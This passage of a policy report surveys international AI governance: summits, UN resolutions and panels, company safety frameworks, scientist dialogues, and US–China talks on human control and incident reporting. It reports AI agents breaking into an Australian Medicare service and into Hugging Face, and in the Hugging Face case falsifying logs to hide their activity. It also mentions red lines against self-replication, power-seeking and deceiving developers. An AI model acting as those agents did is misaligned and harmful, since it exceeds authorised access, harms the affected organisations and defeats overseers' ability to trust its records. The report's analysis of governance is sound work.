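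The blocs now compete over testing too. In July 2026 CAICT, the state-linked Chinese testing body, invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and methods for evaluating large models. European bodies had just approved the first of their own standards to support the AI Act. Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the US and China might split over standards for agents. If they did, a country that bought agents from both would have to decide whose test results to believe.

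## Have summits, UN bodies and scientists produced common norms?

If the EU, the US and China agreed on one test, countries wouldn't have to choose between American and Chinese test results. Since 2023, governments have looked for agreement at AI summits and at the UN, while scientists from several countries have written joint statements and reports on the dangers of AI.

### The summits

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed that the companies building such models had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. Each government remained free to decide what to require of its own companies. On the second day the US, the EU and nine other governments backed a more practical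 plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. China, which had signed the declaration, was not part of that group.

In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work out thresholds of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. Their examples of dangerous capabilities included evading human oversight and helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit. The US and the EU signed, but China did not, although it attended.

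The thresholds never appeared. France called its February 2025 summit the "AI Action Summit", and the summit's statement dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The word "safe" appeared in the statement as one adjective in a list. About 60 signatories endorsed it, including China and the EU. The US and Britain refused to sign, and Britain complained that the statement neglected national security.

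All three blocs signed again in New Delhi in February 2026, along with most of the more than 80 other governments present. The declaration supported voluntary measures by industry and a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI, but contained no commitment on dangerous capabilities. The US could sign without changing its policy because nothing in the declaration limited what it could do. During the summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, still said that the US "totally rejects global governance of artificial intelligence", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

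The G7, a group of rich democracies, has also given less prominence to its own scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, which asks developers to report voluntarily on how they manage risks. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later didn't mention it.

### What companies did after Seoul

The summits' clearest effect on conduct came from a promise by companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, later joined by four more, agreed that by the Paris summit they would publish frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

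By March 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise made there could have prompted at most nine. Several of those nine companies published their frameworks within days of the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. None of the twelve was Chinese, although the Beijing company Zhipu had signed the promise in Seoul.

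In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses and be more open about how they manage risk. These commitments look like a localised version of the ones from Seoul, but they leave out the most demanding part, the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

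The Seoul commitments have also given critics a standard to hold companies to. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later, explaining that the first release had been "experimental". That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Google's attempt to justify the delay is evidence of a norm, though the norm concerned publishing results and Google suffered little beyond bad publicity.

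OpenAI made a much more expensive decision in September 2026, when it said it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am. This is what the Seoul promise requires. However, OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organisations' systems, and fear of another break-in would explain the decision as well as the promise does.

### Resolutions, a panel and a dialogue

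The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The US led the first, in March, and more than 120 countries sponsored it, including China. It encouraged governments to promote testing AI systems and reducing their risks before use, and to help poorer countries benefit from AI. China led the second, in July, with more than 140 sponsors, including the US. It was about giving developing countries access to AI and the skills to use it. Neither resolution is binding, and both leave out military AI, which has its own series of summits.

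The Assembly went further in August 2025 by creating a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both ideas came from an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023, according to IISD (2025), a sustainable-development institute. The panel's 40 members assess existing research and serve in a personal capacity.

When Guterres proposed the panel's members in February 2026, the US demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the US, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She added that the US would not cede authority to bodies open to the influence of authoritarian governments, AP (2026) reported. The panel can only publish findings and has no authority over the US. Two of its members are American.

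The EU and China both supported the panel but wanted different things from it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the EU's speaker stressed scientific excellence and independence. China's delegate asked the panel to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack skills and equipment.

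Governments in general share China's priority of capacity-building. Before the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. This helps explain why UN texts attract so many supporters and contain so little about dangerous models. Most member states have no frontier developer to regulate, and they worry more immediately about being left without the technology.

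The panel presented its first report in Geneva. It estimated that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But its co-chairs chose not to recommend any policy, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. The US sent a White House adviser who spoke about growth and adoption, and the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

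In November a General Assembly committee split over a Russian draft on support for the panel and the dialogue, approving it by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The US and the EU opposed it. The EU objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks had begun, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also called their objections mainly procedural, so the vote shows distrust over who sets the agenda more than disagreement about AI's dangers.

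### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

Finland and Norway proposed something much closer to the testing norm on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland, urges companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

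Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Governments have signed agreements that let that agency's inspectors in to check that no country diverts nuclear material to weapons. The call contains no such agreement. It also doesn't specify the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

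The organisers kept the proposal modest to attract more governments. They didn't ask for a slowdown in AI development, and President Alexander Stubb of Finland left the form of the institution open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Eight of the countries were EU members, including Germany and Spain, but France, Italy and Poland did not sign. Kazakhstan and South Africa signed although both belong to WAICO. Neither the US nor China signed.

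Kratsios gave the American answer at the Security Council two days later. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He argued that each country's legislators should regulate for their own people. Like Trump, he objected to outside authority but not to testing, since he spoke approvingly of the government's testing work with American laboratories.

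The United States had already offered other governments a different idea of responsible conduct in the pro-growth statement from June's Pax Silica summit. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who presented the statement, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A government that signs the statement can describe light regulation as good policy instead of neglect.

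China's reasons for staying out are less clear, since it supports a role for the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council he wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework" soon. Under a consensus rule, either China or the US could block any inspection it disliked. The same article reports that Singapore's foreign minister suggested the UN consider a more gradual approach, a framework convention like the one on climate change. Governments would first agree on general aims and then negotiate detailed duties.

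The European Commission has said it will keep seeking an international agreement despite American opposition. France organised a further declaration on 9 November, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with companies including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when they go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, though it did say that evaluations should cover loss of control.

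### The institutes that do the testing

Britain and the US announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments copied them. In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network, with the EU, the US, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya as members. In an early exercise, several of them tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method changed the results. A common test would require joint work like this.

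The British and American institutes and the network then dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December. The work has changed less than the names, since the British institute still tests for loss of control and for whether AI can help with biological weapons and hacking. At the summits, by contrast, the word "safety" remained in use after most of the commitments had lapsed.

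China is outside the network. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it abroad as China's counterpart to the institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations and lacks the British institute's large testing staff. Political distrust is probably a bigger obstacle to membership. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones, and the commerce secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. A Chinese laboratory has little reason to open its models to an institute whose findings may be used to promote its competitors.

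Even close allies can't count on access to new models. In 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, which cites Politico. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first. This is a sensible precaution with a model that is good at hacking, but it leaves British systems exposed for longer. Under Wendt's account of friendship, we would expect such old allies to share the danger and the warning at the same time.

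Smaller countries are making their own arrangements. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2026, commits the two governments to explore sharing methods for testing and evaluating advanced AI. Neither country has an AI developer as large as the American ones, so their cooperation still depends on others giving them access.

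### Do AI scientists form an epistemic community?

Experts might succeed where diplomats haven't, because governments facing an unfamiliar danger need someone to explain it. Peter Haas developed this idea in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. They gain influence by advising governments and then by taking posts inside them. In earlier work on pollution in the Mediterranean, Haas found that governments took stronger measures where ecologists had gained positions in the administration.

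To show that experts changed a policy, we need to show that the government would have acted differently without them. This is hard because governments also choose experts who agree with them. Three groups of AI scientists nearly meet Haas's definition, though each lacks part of it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have the clearest policy aims. Senior Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, met four times between October 2023 and July 2025. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers about their ability to do these things. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, participants called for emergency plans and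 for developers to demonstrate safety before deployment. Most participants were already worried about extreme risks when the organisers invited them, so their agreement doesn't show what AI researchers in general believe.

They do have access to the Chinese government. Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work in education and research, and participants in the dialogues helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association. China's 2025 safety framework covers several of the dangers on the Beijing list, but the 2024 framework had already mentioned AI that copies itself and seeks power, and its drafters could have taken the idea from many places. The evidence shows at most that the dialogues connected people who could advise Beijing.

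The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities involved a broader group and had a narrower aim. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in April 2025, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University. They agreed on a research agenda with three parts: assessing risks, building systems that can be trusted, and controlling systems after release. They also identified work that rivals could share without losing an advantage, and compared it to the safety information that competing aircraft makers exchange. A better method of testing for loss of control, for example, doesn't make anyone's model more powerful. As might be expected of a research agenda, no government is known to have changed a rule because of it.

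The International AI Safety Report has the widest backing. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, with Bengio as chair, and 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers for the first full edition in January 2025. That edition recorded a sharp disagreement about loss of control, which some experts considered implausible and others likely, and it didn't recommend policies. The report therefore has the authority that the dialogues lack, but not the shared policy aim that Haas's definition requires. The US government supported the first edition but declined to back the second in February 2026, as Bengio confirmed to TIME. China and the EU continued to support it.

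The report's influence is easiest to trace in Europe, where it spread in the way Haas described. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice, and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the report, was a vice-chair. The evidence on China is thinner. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that the report's main categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. Adopting these categories can influence what officials monitor, but it doesn't require companies to test anything.

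The same participants saw a growing consensus because the UN panel's report covers many of the risks in the International AI Safety Report. However, Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and helps to write a set of rules. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached the same conclusion. A government that distrusts him also has a reason to dismiss all three.

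### A cascade of signatures

In the table, the texts with the most support are mostly those with the least to say about testing.

| Text | Support | On testing | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Part of developers' responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US-led UN resolution, 2024 | Consensus | Encouraged | Member states | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Thresholds to follow | Yes | Yes | No |
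| Paris summit, 2025 | About 60 signatories | No commitment | Yes | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 signatories | No commitment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finland–Norway call, 2026 | 20 countries and the Commission | Mandatory before release | Commission and 8 members | No | No |
| Paris call, 2026 | 6 countries and some companies | Some independent tests | 3 members | No | No |

Support at New Delhi passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about a third of all states, but those states accepted only a general wish for trustworthy AI. The Finnish and Norwegian call is a better measure of support for testing. It has 12 signatories from outside the EU. Adding all 27 EU members, because the AI Act already binds them, gives 39 countries, or 20% of the UN's membership. That count is generous, since most of the 12 have only endorsed a statement.

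The summits have produced some changes in conduct as well as signatures. South Korea, which hosted the second summit, has had an AI law since January 2026 that requires developers of the very largest models to assess and reduce their risks. Companies now publish safety frameworks, which hardly existed before 2023, and government institutes examine some models before release. But most of these changes began with a handful of governments and companies in 2023 and 2024, and they show no sign yet of the rapid spread that a cascade would involve.

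In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former leaders and others asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines for AI by the end of 2026 (Semafor, *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*, 2025). None of the texts in the table contains a verifiable red line.

Accidents may have done more than persuasion to produce common norms. Two summits had largely ignored mandatory testing, but demands for it returned in September 2026, within weeks of the break-ins by AI agents. This fits Keck and Sikkink's point about short chains from cause to victim. It also suggests that governments were learning from events, in which case more incidents would bring more support. The US and China, which had seen the same incidents, responded that month by agreeing on a channel to warn each other.

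## What have the US and China agreed on human control and on AI incidents?

The warning channel of September 2026 came out of talks that began under Joe Biden, lapsed, and started again under Trump. Over that time the two governments have promised to keep people in control of some military decisions and to tell each other about serious AI incidents, but they have put very little of this in writing.

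### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and this mismatch may be one reason. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two sides also had different aims. China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, while the Americans saw them as specialised work on AI risks. A Chinese official could therefore count a friendly meeting as a success even if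 it settled nothing about AI.

The two presidents met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

The Lima sentence covers the decision to launch but doesn't mention the systems that detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to act on a computer's warning has little real control over the decision. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States had already gone further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. Biden therefore gave up nothing in Lima, but China's agreement was new. Extending the agreement to warning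 systems would be harder to negotiate. Researchers at CISS, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and advise the two sides to look for red lines both can accept.

The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US president. Official talks stopped for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing.

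At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI, Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the first meeting might try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

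### The incidents of summer 2026

Before the talks could start, AI agents broke into several computer systems. In June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. In July nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

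The best-known victims were an American company and an Australian agency, and neither incident set Washington against Beijing. But if the Medicare service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, investigators in Beijing would have traced the break-in to an American company, perhaps found doctored logs, and had little reason to believe it was an accident. A CISS paper warns that either side could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A prompt call from Washington would at least offer another explanation, though Beijing might not believe it.

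However, a government can't report an incident it hasn't heard about. OpenAI says it discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July, so a hotline would have been no use for the first week. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days before OpenAI's discovery.

Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to do so. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the Australian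 one would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because nobody seems to have been hurt.

### The two texts of September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng held the first talks in New York on 20 September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying they were part of the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Responsibility for AI talks had thus moved from the security officials and diplomats who met in Geneva to the people who negotiate tariffs.

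Xi met Trump at the White House four days later and repeated his call for AI to remain under human control. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI*. Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

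| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on SI's "risks and benefits" | To exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

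The texts match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as preferring it because "artificial means it's fake". The Chinese text doesn't use the term. On 26 September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that Beijing took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, but did not adopt it.

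The difference is harmless for now because the Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general. But most people who work on AI use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. A later American government that went back to this meaning could argue that an accident with an ordinary hacking agent wasn't an "SI incident", so the government had no duty to report it.

A bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, according to EconoTimes, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without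 shared criteria, a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Trump's remarks suggest another limit, which is that the US may withhold information to protect its lead. He told reporters after the summit that the US led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". A useful warning about a runaway agent would include which model was involved, how it got out and what might stop it. From these details, Beijing could learn some of what American models can do and where they are weak. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

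### Shenzhen

Bessent set out a more ambitious plan on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would bring the testing norm into the bilateral talks for the first time, but it was only the American account of the agenda, and China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention testing. Bessent also didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). China's report of his call with He Lifeng four days earlier, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), recorded "serious concern" about American trade restrictions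 but didn't mention AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. Accounts of what they said about AI differ considerably.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua also reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Its account of the AI discussion doesn't mention military decisions.

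Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some limits on AI would be good, at least minimal ones. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they hadn't discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

Bessent went furthest, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

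Bessent's two sentences describe different rules. Under the first, a person would have to take part whenever an AI system chose a target. Under the second, a general could approve an operation in the morning and leave software to choose targets for the rest of the day. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army had sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He feared that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders on any side would come to rely on AI under wartime pressure.

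None of the written statements released after the talks contains the agreement, as VOA also reports. Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have read a military promise into Xi's usual remarks about human control. Either way, the agreement is of little use as a norm, because if China's army handed an operation over to software, Beijing could say it had never promised not to, and other governments would have no written commitment to cite.

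It isn't clear that the dialogue's November exchange took place. The governments had announced no date for it by 17 November. Either government could count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, but Xinhua's account doesn't describe it that way. There is also no public sign of the results expected from an exchange, such as a threshold for incidents, a list of contacts or a common testing method.

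### Military norms beyond the two powers

The promise that Bessent described adds little to what both countries had accepted years before. They belong to a UN convention on certain conventional weapons, whose members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2019 the members agreed by consensus that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI), and this principle isn't limited to "major" operations.

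The US also wrote the most detailed set of military norms, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version, published in November 2023, calls on armed forces to test their AI systems, put senior officials in charge of the most dangerous uses and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, including most EU members but not China. A February 2023 draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out.

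US and Chinese support has declined at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Both countries endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the US endorsed the statement but China didn't. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, both declined to sign a text on human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed it, including France, Germany and the Netherlands.

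American votes at the UN have changed too. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The US, which had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, voted against it, and China abstained. The Assembly also voted 167 to 5 to hold informal talks on military AI in general. The US opposed this as well, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American shift on autonomous weapons partly to the change of administration. The shift fits the Trump administration's stance on civilian AI, in that it will privately promise Beijing something it votes against at the UN.

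EU governments have mostly pushed for more. None voted against either resolution, and only Poland abstained on the one about autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states, including 15 EU members, said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument on such weapons, using the text under discussion in Geneva. EU governments disagree about what the law already requires. Austria argues that the laws of war already require human control and judgement, while a group including France and Germany holds that the kind of human involvement required depends on the context. The US considers human control and judgement useful guidance but denies that the law already requires them.

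The US and China both insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the Geneva talks' description of autonomous weapons, which puts them closer to each other than to most of Europe on this point. Most other states wanted to drop the word, partly because it could leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property. The US at first supported a compromise that would keep the word but add an explanation.

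### Where this leaves the EU

The EU is not part of the bilateral talks or the incident channel. If an American company's AI agent shut down a hospital in Germany, the September texts would not require the US to tell Germany. The AI Act would require the model's provider to report the incident, so the EU might learn of it from the provider.

This reporting duty is the kind of domestic system that Triolo thinks the US and China need before their channel can work. The EU has a rule for collecting reports from companies but no agreement with Beijing or Washington on sharing them, while the US and China have a channel but lack such a rule. If the two countries set a threshold for "serious" incidents without the EU, European governments may have to accept a definition they had no part in writing.

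### How far each commitment goes

The table judges the commitments by the first three levels of agreement.

| Commitment | Shared words | Shared rule | Practice kept at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Yes | Yes, but only for the decision to launch | No known case |
| Dialogue on AI or SI, 2026 | Mostly, under two names | Only to meet again | None so far |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Mostly, under two names | No, without a threshold | No known use |
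| Humans in major military operations, 2026 | In Bessent's account only | No | No known case |

The Lima statement is the firmest of the four because it is clear what would violate it. So far it hasn't required either government to give anything up, since there is no sign that either wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel could become much more demanding if the two sides agreed on a reporting threshold, because each would then have to disclose failures that embarrassed its own companies.

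There is no evidence of the fourth level, shared identity. The warmest words came from Trump. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that he told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". That assurance rests on the two leaders personally, and Trump has about two years left in office. After returning, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

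### First steps of a norm, or crisis management?

Arguably, a norm is beginning to form. Human control has come up in talks under two American presidents with opposite views on regulating AI. If Bessent's account is right, the scope of human control has grown in two years from nuclear weapons to any major military operation. Even Trump, who has called warnings of AI catastrophe a "hoax", now accepts minimal limits. Bessent's plan to compare ways of testing models before release goes beyond what a hotline would require.

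Some experts favour building on small steps like these. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work such as technical exchanges on evaluation and joint exercises. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation.

But crisis management explains the same commitments with fewer assumptions. Two governments that dislike and distrust each other still have good reason to avoid a war that starts with a software fault. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons without seeing themselves as one group. Bessent described the dialogue in terms of crisis management, saying it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council,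 thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

The history of the talks supports this more cautious reading. The Geneva channel did not outlast Biden's presidency, though it probably would have if officials had come to regard talking about AI risks as what responsible powers do. Other disputes could also halt the new dialogue, especially now that the same officials handle tariffs. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

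The evidence for a growing norm is weaker than it first appears. The only source for the wider military promise is one American official, and the exchange on testing is still only a plan, which China hasn't publicly endorsed. On present evidence, the US and China have agreed to manage crises but not yet on how to do it.

A working channel could still produce better evidence. Suppose an American AI agent got into a Chinese power company's network, did no damage, and left unnoticed. If Washington cared only about avoiding a crisis, it would have a reason to keep quiet, because a warning would expose an American failure and start the quarrel the channel was meant to prevent. If it reported the break-in anyway because it thought China was entitled to know, it would be following a norm. Outsiders might not hear about it for years, since both governments would probably keep the message secret.

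## Which competitive and security pressures break shared norms?

The risk of helping a rival affects more than warnings about runaway agents. The US and China each want the other to be careful, but each fears that its own caution will let the other get ahead. Theorists have described this fear as a security dilemma and as a concern with relative gains, and several mathematical models show when it leads rivals to drop precautions that both would rather keep.

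### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours can't be sure it won't attack, so they arm too. Everyone ends up less safe, although nobody wanted a war. Robert Jervis added in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one.

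AI that finds flaws in software arguably has both features. A bank can use it to repair its systems, but a hacker can use it to break in and needs only one flaw that the bank missed. In September 2026, China's minister of state security warned about Anthropic's Mythos and also named OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The models' capabilities alarmed him even though, according to Martin (2026) in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

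Commercial and military AI are also hard to separate, because the same chips can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks targets. The American chip rule of November 2026 is meant to separate them by exempting the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. But Alibaba and ByteDance, which run such systems, also build general-purpose models.

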